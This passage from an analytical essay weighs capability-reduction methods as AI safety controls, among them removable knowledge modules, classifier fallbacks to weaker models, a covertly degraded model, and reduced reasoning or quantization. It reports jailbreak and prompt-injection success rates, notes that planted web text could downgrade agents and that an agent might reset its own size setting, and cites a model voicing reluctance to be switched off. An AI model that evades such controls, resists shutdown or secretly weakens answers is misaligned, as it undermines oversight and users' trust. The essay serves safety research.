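Star Elastic's results on customer-service agents are less consistent. The airline score fell from 43.3 to 24.7, the retail score from 59.4 to 49.1, and the telecom score only from 33.3 to 29.3. An operator couldn't have predicted the telecom result from the airline one, and so has to measure the loss for the particular task and harm.

### Efficiency tools as safety controls

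Engineers built these models to save money, time and energy, and trained each small size to be as capable as possible. A safety control, however, has to remove some capability. The scores above also don't measure refusals or honesty.

Running a model at a smaller size also makes it faster, so a size control can give defenders less time, whereas a throttle gives them more. On an H100 chip handling as many simultaneous requests as its memory allowed, the smallest Star Elastic model produced text 2.4 times as fast as the full one.

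The model can use that speed to reason for longer. Taghibakhshi and colleagues used one size for reasoning and another for writing the answer. Over a wide range of time limits, the best results came from reasoning with the 2.8-billion size and answering with the full one. Switching sizes gave up to 16 per cent higher accuracy than Nvidia's usual method. An operator who shrinks the reasoning stage without changing the time limit may therefore get a *more* capable system, so a size control also needs a token budget.

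These models also cannot shrink very far. Star Elastic's smallest size is about 40% of the full model, and Taghibakhshi and colleagues describe tenfold compression as an open problem. If a harm becomes impossible only at a tenth of full size, none of the available sizes would prevent it.

These models are easy to restore to full size because every size shares one set of parameters. The operator only has to change a setting, although current software then has to process the conversation again at the new size. But, as with clock speed, an agent might be able to change the setting itself. To prevent this, the operator could load only the small size and keep the remaining parameters on another machine, though restoring the full size would then take longer.

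### Giving one subject its own parameters

Running a model at a smaller size can't remove its knowledge of viruses while leaving its knowledge of poetry intact, because ordinary training mixes the two. To remove only one, the model has to store them in different places.

At each training step, a gradient shows how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the training text. In most of the paper's applications, each mask value is either 1, which allows the change, or 0, which blocks it. For example, the mask can let text about viruses change only one region of the network. Deleting that region after training should remove most of what the model learned from that text.

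Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed selective gradient masking, an improved version of gradient routing, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. In their main test, biology stood in for a dangerous subject. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of every layer for biology: one attention head out of 32 and 64 feed-forward neurons out of 4,096. A classifier labelled the articles, and each kind of text had its own training rule.

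| Training text | Parts the model uses | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as biology | The whole model | Only the reserved part |
| Marked as something else | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
| Left unmarked | The whole model | The whole model |

The second rule teaches the model to manage without the reserved part. After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved parameters to zero.

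An alternative is to leave biology out of the training data. Developers already filter data this way, but their labels are unreliable. One classifier caught 98 per cent of hazardous biology text, but only 44 per cent of the text it flagged was hazardous. Selective gradient masking is less affected by biology text that the labels miss. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, unlabelled biology text mostly changes that part too, because the model already uses that part to predict such text.

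Shilov and colleagues measured how much of a subject remains after removal when some of the text on it was not marked. They trained smaller models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unmarked. After the removal, a model trained with 144 million unmarked Spanish tokens was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leak of less than 1 per cent. The leak was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

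On Wikipedia data, the method gave a better trade-off than filtering because it left the model worse at biology for any given level of general ability. It also slowed general learning by as much as a 5 or 6 per cent cut in training compute would.

### Teaching the subject back

Removing knowledge from a model gives little protection if anyone can quickly restore it. When Shilov and colleagues trained their stripped model on biology again, it took 92 million biology tokens to match an ordinary model. A model built on strictly filtered data took the same amount, and one built on more lightly filtered data took 85 million. A model treated with RMU, a common method for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject, took only 13 million, which suggests that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

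The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning the subject took roughly two-thirds as much text as learning it the first time. Someone with access to the parameters and enough biology text can still do that, but the method keeps them from recovering the knowledge with only a little text.

Switching off part of a model doesn't help against a user who puts the missing facts in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as filtering is. They also note that their models are tiny and they measured how well the models predicted text instead of testing dangerous skills directly.

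### Several removable subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects in one model. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each subject. In their main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module but trains the rest of the model only half the time. On general text, GRAM sometimes switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with modules on or off.

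With four modules that can each be switched on or off, a single training run produces a model with 16 possible combinations of capabilities. A hospital, for example, could use the model with the virology module on and the cybersecurity module off. Filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each combination.

Roland and colleagues express ability as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to do equally well. In a test on children's stories, removing a topic brought its ratio down to 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without the topic. The ratio for general stories stayed at 0.94. The ratio for the removed topic is still as high as 0.61 because a model that writes good English will predict much of any story.

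When Roland and colleagues left half of their real-world data unlabelled, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. GRAM's advantage was smaller with complete labels. In that case, LoRA adapters (small add-ons trained on top of a filtered model) did about as well as GRAM, though they interfered with each other when several were on at once.

The method worked in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. On the removed subject, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. But Roland and colleagues write on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A future model without its virology module might therefore be better at virology than today's model is with one. The researchers also say that Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models.

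GRAM resisted retraining roughly as well as filtering did, but Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens per subject in their test. That is a much weaker attack than the 92 million tokens used in the Wikipedia test, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the skill.

GRAM's modules can also be switched on partially. Gradually raising a module's weight from zero to one restored the model's ability in that module's subject to the ordinary model's level and left its general ability unchanged. This makes GRAM the closest thing so far to a throttle for a single skill.

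### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Both of those methods have to be applied from the start of training. REX, which Jin and colleagues published in October 2026, works on mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. For each layer, they found the eight experts that hazardous text used most relative to general text, and added copies of them. They then weakened the original experts and continued training. During this training, hazardous text could change only the copies, general text was processed without them, and the router learned to send hazardous text to them. Finally, they removed the copies and applied RMU lightly to remove the remaining hazardous knowledge.

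The table shows scores on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which random guessing scores 25 per cent, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Hazardous biology, original | New experts attached | New experts removed | Removed after further training | General knowledge, original | General knowledge, experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
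| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 85.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 74.3 | 68.7 |

These are large reductions in models that people use. On Qwen3.5, REX removed 87 per cent of the model's above-chance score on a test of weapons knowledge. By filtering pretraining data, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed about a third of a model's above-chance score on a different such test.

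For the column on further training, Jin and colleagues trained the complete model with the new experts attached, then removed those experts along with anything hazardous the model had relearned in them. RMU has no removable experts, and its score on Qwen3.5 rose from 44.1 to 78.3 after the same training. The test shows that a developer can keep improving a model without undoing the removal, but it doesn't cover an outsider who downloads the stripped model and trains it on biology, which is the bigger worry with open-weight models.

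There is also some doubt about how much of the knowledge moved to the new experts. Removing them from Intern-S2 lowered its biology score only from 79.4 to 64.3, and the RMU clean-up then lowered it to 29.6. So most of the reduction came from the kind of unlearning that Shilov and colleagues found easy to reverse. Intern-S2's score also rebounded the most after further training.

### Whether skills come apart

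Removing one subject from a model also damages its performance on related subjects. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the points lost on MMLU, although they make up only 15 per cent of its questions. Qwen3.5 lost 5.2 points overall, which implies a loss of 20 to 26 points on biology and health. This would make the model much less useful to a doctor but hardly affect an accountant.

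Hacking may be harder to separate from other abilities. REX cut Qwen3.5's score on a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from 57.6 to 28.2, while its general knowledge score fell by less than two points. None of the general tests measured programming, though, so a software company can't tell from this result whether the model can still repair its code. On Gemma 4, the same removal cut the school mathematics score from 71.4 to 53.6, and further training then recovered most of the loss.

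The tests mostly measure knowledge. That is reasonable for biological weapons, where specialist facts matter a good deal, but less convincing for an agent that breaks into a network by trial and error. In a LessWrong comment, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a reader asks whether removing knowledge helps once a model can work it out for itself. The answer probably depends on the subject, because a model can test a guess about software in seconds but would need a laboratory to test one about a virus.

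Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a wanted one, clean separation may be impossible by any method.

### Turning down or taking out

A size control lowers the cap, *C*. Removing a skill raises *H*, the compute needed for one particular harm, and ideally leaves *T*, the compute the task needs, unchanged. It can therefore create a usable range for the cap where none existed. If a task needs 20 units of compute and a harm needs 15, shrinking the model can't help, because any cap that allows the task also allows the harm. But removing the knowledge behind the harm might raise its requirement to 60.

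Removing a module only works for harms that somebody named before or during training. A missing virology module makes no difference to an agent that is deleting files. Operators can shrink the whole model without such a list, so they can respond at once when an agent does something alarming that nobody anticipated. Most nested models shrink too little for this to be a strong response, so operators would still want a way to stop the agent altogether.

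A nested model returns to full size with the same parameters it had before, but a removed skill can be restored only if someone kept the removed part, and even then it may not fully recover. Reattaching the experts brought Qwen3.5's score on hazardous biology back to 80.8, compared with 83.2 originally, but brought Intern-S2's back to only 61.9, compared with 83.4 originally.

When a model's knowledge of a subject depends on a separate module, a developer can publish the model without it, store the module on its own servers and attach it there for vetted laboratories. An agent running on the published copy can't restore the module by changing a setting, because the module isn't on the machine. It would have to steal the module or learn the subject again.

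## Sending risky requests to a weaker model

A company that runs a model for its users can give some of them a less capable system without changing the model. When a request looks dangerous, the company sends it to a weaker model, called a fallback model, that answers instead. Anthropic has done this on a large scale since it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Fable 5 has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations because it is so good at hacking. Unlike Mythos, Fable has classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen text for dangerous subjects. When a classifier flags a request, one of Anthropic's weaker Opus models answers it. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and that in the other sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos.

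### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how this works for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including requests, files, search results and stored memories. They can also stop an answer partway through. Anthropic's apps then rerun the request on an Opus model in the same conversation, show a notice, and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

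Opus stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back to Fable, which they can do at any time. Anthropic suggests editing the original message before retrying, because it is still part of the conversation and may set off the classifier again.

Users can also turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until the user rewrites it or sends it to a weaker model by hand. Developers who connect their own programs to Fable get a refusal with a reason by default, and have to set up any fallback themselves. Opus has its own safety checks, so it may refuse too.

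Returning to Fable is easy because Anthropic never altered it. Fable keeps serving other users with the same parameters, and the conversation is still there. The main technical drawback is that a newly selected model has to process the whole conversation from the beginning.

Having to switch back manually could be a nuisance when an agent is on a long job. If the agent opens a web page about toxins while researching a company, a classifier may flag the page, and Opus would do the rest of the job unless somebody noticed and switched back. In principle, an outsider could plant such text on a website to downgrade other people's agents.

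### What the classifiers look for

| Subject | Examples of flagged requests | Anthropic's main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Building malware or tools for attacks | Fable could make attacks much easier and cheaper |
| Biology and chemistry | Virology, toxicology, designing drugs and other molecules | Fable could help a well-resourced group develop weapons |
| Distillation | Collecting Fable's answers to train another model | The copy might have no safeguards |
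| Developing leading AI models | Designing AI chips, building systems to train a model across many machines | Fable could speed up developers who take fewer precautions |

Harmless and harmful work overlap in all four. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a high blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People who make live vaccines have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against. A classifier that has only the text of a request often cannot tell a vaccine maker from someone pretending to be one.

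### False alarms

Anthropic chose to release Fable sooner and block too much, including almost all questions about biology, rather than wait until the classifiers were more precise. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, publicly called the safeguards a little too trigger-happy.

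The average is under 5 per cent, but these alarms are spread unevenly across users. An accountant might use Fable for months without seeing one, while a biologist at launch would have seen them constantly. Anthropic also warns people doing routine security work to expect high fallback rates.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules for separating allowed from restricted content, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. Fable now answers most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

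The number of fallbacks can fall because the classifier became more precise or just because it became more lenient. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifier's boundary to catch some requests that were very probably harmless, as a safety margin, and the revision let many of those through. It checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement doesn't give the share that either version misses. Outsiders can measure how the revision affected users, but they would need that share to measure how it affected safety.

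### The classifier and the fallback model

How much the arrangement protects people depends on two things: how often the classifier misses a dangerous request, and what the fallback model can do with the ones it catches. Write *m* for the share of dangerous requests that the classifier misses, *F* for the chance that Fable would complete one, and *O* for the chance that Opus would. The chance that a dangerous request succeeds is

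*m* × *F* + (1 − *m*) × *O*

Suppose Fable would succeed at dangerous requests 60 per cent of the time and Opus 10 per cent, and the classifier misses 2 per cent of these requests. The overall success rate is then 11 per cent, with 1.2 points coming from requests Fable answers and 9.8 from those sent to Opus. A perfect classifier would only lower this to 10 per cent, whereas a fallback model with no dangerous skill would lower it to 1.2 per cent. Refusing flagged requests outright would also lower it to 1.2 per cent, but is worse for users whose harmless requests are flagged by mistake.

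The evidence on *m* is good for simple attacks. An outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful hacking requests, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards), and Anthropic reports that Fable complied with none. A public contest with more than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request), but AISI made progress towards one in a short initial trial.

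Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within weeks of their launch, and a jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). An attacker can still retry many times, and Anthropic keeps records for 30 days partly to catch people who do. Anthropic says it aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

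As for *O*, the fallback model is weaker at hacking but far from harmless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the two models, reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, because the classifiers send nearly all of that work to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scores far higher on tests such as writing exploits, so the fallback removes a lot of ability. Users can still get whatever Opus 4.8 can do that its own safeguards don't block.

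Anthropic moved the fallback for biology requests to the newer Opus 5 but kept Opus 4.8 for hacking requests. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 itself sends risky hacking requests to Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. This suggests that Opus 5 still became too good at hacking, perhaps because general programming skill carries over. The method becomes less effective as the weaker models improve. In a test of 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3 per cent, so falling back from Mythos 5.2 to Opus 5.5 would remove little ability to find flaws. A company that relies on this method therefore has to keep an older model running or train one that lacks the skill.

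The arrangement also gives no protection if someone steals the parameters. Fable keeps all of Mythos's knowledge of biology and hacking, unlike a model whose developers have removed a skill, and a thief would run it without the classifiers. Anthropic concedes that if a highly capable state made a determined attempt to access the unprotected biology skills, for example by stealing the parameters, it would have a significant chance of succeeding.

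### The reduction users could not see

Anthropic first treated requests about developing leading AI models differently from the other three subjects. Fable would go on answering, but less well, and the user would not be told. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which listed three methods as examples:

- Prompt modification changes the text of the request before the model reads it.
- Steering vectors are lists of numbers added to the model's internal signals while it runs, which push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
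- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of parameters, often in an add-on, and leaves the rest as they were.

The card did not specify which of these Fable used. In principle, Anthropic could switch any of them on for one request and off for the next, so they can be as easy to reverse as a fallback. But a user who doesn't know about a reduction can't ask anyone to reverse it.

Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It restricted this work because Fable could help other developers build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's own without comparable safeguards. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company said it hid the restriction so that it could release it quickly with very few false alarms. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time,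 while a hidden one can be narrower.

Critics objected fiercely. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned". Other critics worried that academics could no longer measure Fable's abilities properly. A researcher who got a poor answer about training a model couldn't tell whether Fable was bad at the task, the question was badly put, or Anthropic had weakened the answer. With a visible fallback, the researcher could see from the label whether the answer had been weakened.

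This seems to be the strongest argument against hiding a reduction, and it holds even though the reduction affected only a small share of traffic. Anyone whose work came near the restricted subject had reason to doubt every answer, including those Anthropic had not weakened. A weakened answer can also do damage. If it contains a subtle error in a program, the user may build on the error for weeks, whereas a user who is refused loses only the time it takes to ask someone else.

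Anthropic is right that an attacker who sees every fallback can keep rewording the request until the notices stop. But the company had announced the hidden measure on page 13 of a 319-page document. A determined competitor would probably have read it, and could have looked for weakened answers by running Fable's code and comparing it with code from other models. The secrecy therefore worked less well against competitors, its intended targets, than against ordinary users, who were less likely to know about the measure.

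Developers can also discourage probing without deceiving anyone. Anthropic now charges for requests about biology, distillation or AI development that its classifiers block before Fable writes anything. This makes large-scale trial and error more expensive, but honest users also pay when the classifiers block their requests by mistake.

### What Anthropic changed, and what it kept

Anthropic backed down the day after the launch and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It announced that flagged requests about AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking and biology already did, and that developers would get a reason with each refusal. By 11 June it had updated the system card to match. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers, which is consistent with its earlier argument that visible safeguards have to be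 broader.

Anthropic kept the restriction. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company gave two reasons: its terms of service forbid using Claude to build competing models, and it doesn't want foreign adversaries to use Fable to improve their own AI chips.

Some critics had objected to the restriction itself, so making it visible did not satisfy them. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for AI research while denying it to everyone else. In his view, this does not slow the most advanced work at all, and it increases the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the episode strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. A company that limits its rivals' access for safety reasons also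 profits from doing so, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it chose what to restrict for safety or for profit.

### Fable 5.2

The arrangement was still in place when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are again the same underlying model, and that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply to use Mythos. For everyone else, flagged hacking requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5.

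Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. Hacking blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent. If those two subjects made up nearly all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned hacking, because 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones.

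Requests for defensive security work can still trigger the switch to a weaker model. Le Goff reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that, in an independent evaluation, Fable 5.2 switched to Opus 4.8 when asked for a plan to make an application more secure. Le Goff advises anyone comparing models to check which one answered.

Anthropic also limited Fable 5.2's skill at some kinds of AI research during training, including designing better language models and speeding up the programs that run on AI chips. The company says the model performs at about the level of Opus 5.5 in these areas and reports no loss in ordinary programming. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the evaluator METR had tested an earlier version that was better at AI research. He speculates that Anthropic may have weakened the final version to stay below a threshold in its safety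 policy, which concerns AI doubling the company's rate of progress.

This limit is public, unlike the hidden one in June, but much harder to undo. Users can't recover the missing skill by selecting a different model, and because Mythos 5.2 has the same parameters, the vetted organisations don't have it either.

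## Whether safety behaviour survives a cut in capacity

A cut in capacity should make a system too weak to do harm before it weakens the system's safety behaviour. The safety behaviour should therefore need less compute than the harm does. If it needs more, then at some compute levels the system can still do the harm but no longer refuses reliably. An operator who cuts capacity for safety could leave the system at one of those levels.

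For a single harmful request,

chance of harm = chance the model complies × chance it succeeds if it complies

A cut in capacity usually makes a model less likely to succeed at the tasks it attempts, but it can still raise the chance of harm if the model complies with more harmful requests. Suppose a model complies with 5 per cent of harmful requests and succeeds at 60 per cent of those, so that 3 per cent of harmful requests lead to harm. If a cut lowers its success rate to 40 per cent but raises compliance to 20 per cent, that figure rises to 8 per cent. How compliance changes depends partly on whether the operator reduces reasoning time, numerical precision or the number of parameters.

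### Less time to reason

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measured how well two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resisted manipulation as they reasoned for longer. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker wrote to try to make it answer 42 whatever the problem was. Another test hid instructions in a web page. In most of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased, although OpenAI had not trained the models against the attacks. An operator who cuts reasoning time therefore loses some of that protection.

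Forty people also attacked o1-preview by hand at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They then tried each successful attack at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Attacks from other levels that also worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |

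Dropping from the highest level to the lowest halved the work an attacker had to do. Dropping only to level 3 made new attacks easier to find but hardly changed how many existing attacks worked. Each level's average comes from 20 successful attacks, so the small differences between levels 2, 3 and 4 are probably due to chance.

More reasoning did not help when the rule itself was vague, because a model can use reasoning to apply a rule it knows but not to settle what an ambiguous rule forbids. Attackers could reword a harmful request to look like an ordinary question on a related subject, and this worked within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

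At all but the lowest level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. At the smallest budgets, some arithmetic attacks failed because the model could not carry out the attacker's instructions, such as multiplying the right answer by seven. Operators hope that harmful skills will disappear first in this way, but it happened only in a few artificial tests.

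### Harm the model has to work out

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose became clear only when the model combined information from different parts of a text. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120b gave a safe answer at least 98 per cent of the time when the text stated the harmful request outright, but when it had to infer the request, the safety of its answers depended heavily on how much reasoning it did.

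| Reasoning effort | Safe answers, short text | Safe answers, 64,000-token text |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

An answer counted as unsafe only if an AI judge gave it the top score for fulfilling the harmful request. At low effort, the model fully carried out the hidden request in 88 per cent of its answers to long texts, so it had lost most of its caution but could still do the work.

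Fu and colleagues also examined the reasoning of a smaller version, GPT-oss-20b, on texts of 16,000 tokens. Going from high to low effort shortened its reasoning by about 92 per cent. At low effort it failed to recognise the harmful purpose in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent at high effort.

These requests need only a short written answer, so *H* is tiny and no practical cut in reasoning would prevent the harm. A strict token budget could still stop a model that complies with a harmful request from completing a long network intrusion. Low-effort modes are therefore riskiest where a single answer is enough to cause harm.

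Anthropic published more mixed results in September 2026 for two models, each tested with extended thinking on and off. The tests measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. An attack program made 200 attempts at each scenario, and the table gives the share that succeeded.

| Test | Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
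| Coding, earlier attack program | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 3.61% |
| Coding, earlier attack program | Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attack program | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 84.94% |
| Coding, stronger attack program | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 3.57% |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4.86% |

Switching thinking off helped the attacker in four of the six comparisons. The coding results for Opus 5 are hard to interpret because Anthropic's classifiers sent many of its requests to an older model. The results for Sonnet 5 are a better guide, and the stronger attack program's success rate against that model doubled when thinking was switched off.

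### When less reasoning improves conduct

Longer reasoning can also make a model worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built several tasks where this happens. In one, models were told that you have an apple and an orange, then given irrelevant mathematical statements, and then had to say how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time with a lot. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70 per cent in its shortest attempts and 30 per cent in its longest. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. As some models reasoned for longer, they relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress.

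Gema and colleagues also gave models multiple-choice questions about safety. One set asked how the model felt about people switching it off. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted this in 60 per cent of its answers with the least reasoning and 47 per cent with the most. OpenAI's o3 moved slightly the other way, from 72 to 76 per cent, and DeepSeek R1 barely changed. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

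The Sonnet 4 result is weak evidence that cutting a model's capacity makes it easier to switch off, because nobody in the experiment tried to switch the model off. When asked about being switched off, the model tended to reply that it had no wish to continue if it did no reasoning, but with a lot of reasoning it described a reluctance and questioned whether the reluctance was real.

The evidence on refusals is better. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, keeping the parameters the same. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes, from 47.1 to 52.8 per cent in the smallest model and from 18.3 to 20.0 per cent in the largest, though the difference in the largest may be due to chance. Switching thinking off in these models would save compute and make their answers slightly safer.

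Medium effort can also give the best result. In *RT-Safe* (2026), a test of agents acting in real time in a simulated physical environment, the model Sol had a collision count of 36.8 at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at high.

The effect of longer reasoning on safety also depends on whether outsiders can see it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that longer reasoning helps smaller open models resist attacks. But when they assumed that an attacker could also read the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less safe. This is probably because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to write something harmful, even if it then refuses in its answer.

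### Quick responses and worked-out judgements

There is more than one kind of safety behaviour, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Some safety behaviour is a quick learned response to familiar kinds of request. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) predicted whether four open-weight models would refuse, using only the models' internal signals before they had written any visible reasoning. The predictions were 76 to 88 per cent accurate. Switching thinking on or off left the outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts. Where the outcome changed, three of the models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth became less willing to answer either.

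That fourth model was GPT-oss-20b, which Fu and colleagues found to be heavily dependent on its reasoning. The results probably differ mainly because the requests did. A model can recognise a plain request for something forbidden almost at once, so a cut in reasoning has little effect. A purpose scattered across a long document is harder to recognise, and a model that stops reasoning early may comply without noticing it.

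Weighing consequences also seems to take reasoning, though not in every model. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 285 prompts to study whether models put protecting someone ahead of the wider consequences. Several models put protection first less often when they did more thinking, but others changed little or reversed direction as effort rose.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds the most protection to models that are already robust, because they have learned from attacked examples and can apply that training to new ones. Cutting reasoning may therefore remove more protection from a robust model than from a less robust one, even if the robust model remains safer overall.

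This suggests that, in a low-effort mode, the agent moving a hospital's records would still refuse a blunt request to publish them, but would be less likely to notice that a series of ordinary-looking transfers was sending them to an outsider.

### Rounding the parameters

Quantization stores a model's parameters less precisely. Most models use 16 bits for each parameter, which allows 65,536 different values. A four-bit copy allows only 16. In a common method, 64 parameters share a step size *s* and a lowest value *b*, and the copy replaces each parameter with

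*s* × *q* + *b*

where *q* is a whole number from 0 to 15. If the 64 parameters run from −0.8 to 0.7, the step is 0.1, and a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Storing *s* and *b* adds half a bit per parameter, so the copy takes 4.5 bits instead of 16, or 28 per cent of the space. It often writes faster too, because the chip has less data to load for each token.

People usually check that a quantized copy of a model still gives good answers, but assume that it still refuses the same requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested that assumption on six models with up to about seven billion parameters. Of the 11 four-bit copies made with two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, seven refused far fewer harmful requests than the originals, even though their answer quality improved or stayed within two points.

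| Model | Method | Change in answer quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |

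In the AWQ copy of the three-billion-parameter Llama model, refusal of harmful requests fell by 22.73 points and quality by 0.83 points, both on a 100-point scale. The drop in refusal was about 27 times the drop in quality. As a percentage of the original's refusal rate, the loss was at least 22.73 per cent, because the original can't have refused more than 100 per cent of harmful requests. The percentage loss in quality was less than 5 per cent unless the original scored below 17 out of 100.

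The quality measure, BERTScore, compares the wording and meaning of an answer with a reference answer. It doesn't test whether a model can solve hard problems, and an 8-point rise after rounding suggests that it is a poor guide to ability. Somebody might still release the copy because of such a score. If the original complied with 5 per cent of harmful requests, the copy would comply with about 28 per cent, and its skill at carrying them out would have to fall by more than four-fifths to keep the chance of harm from rising.

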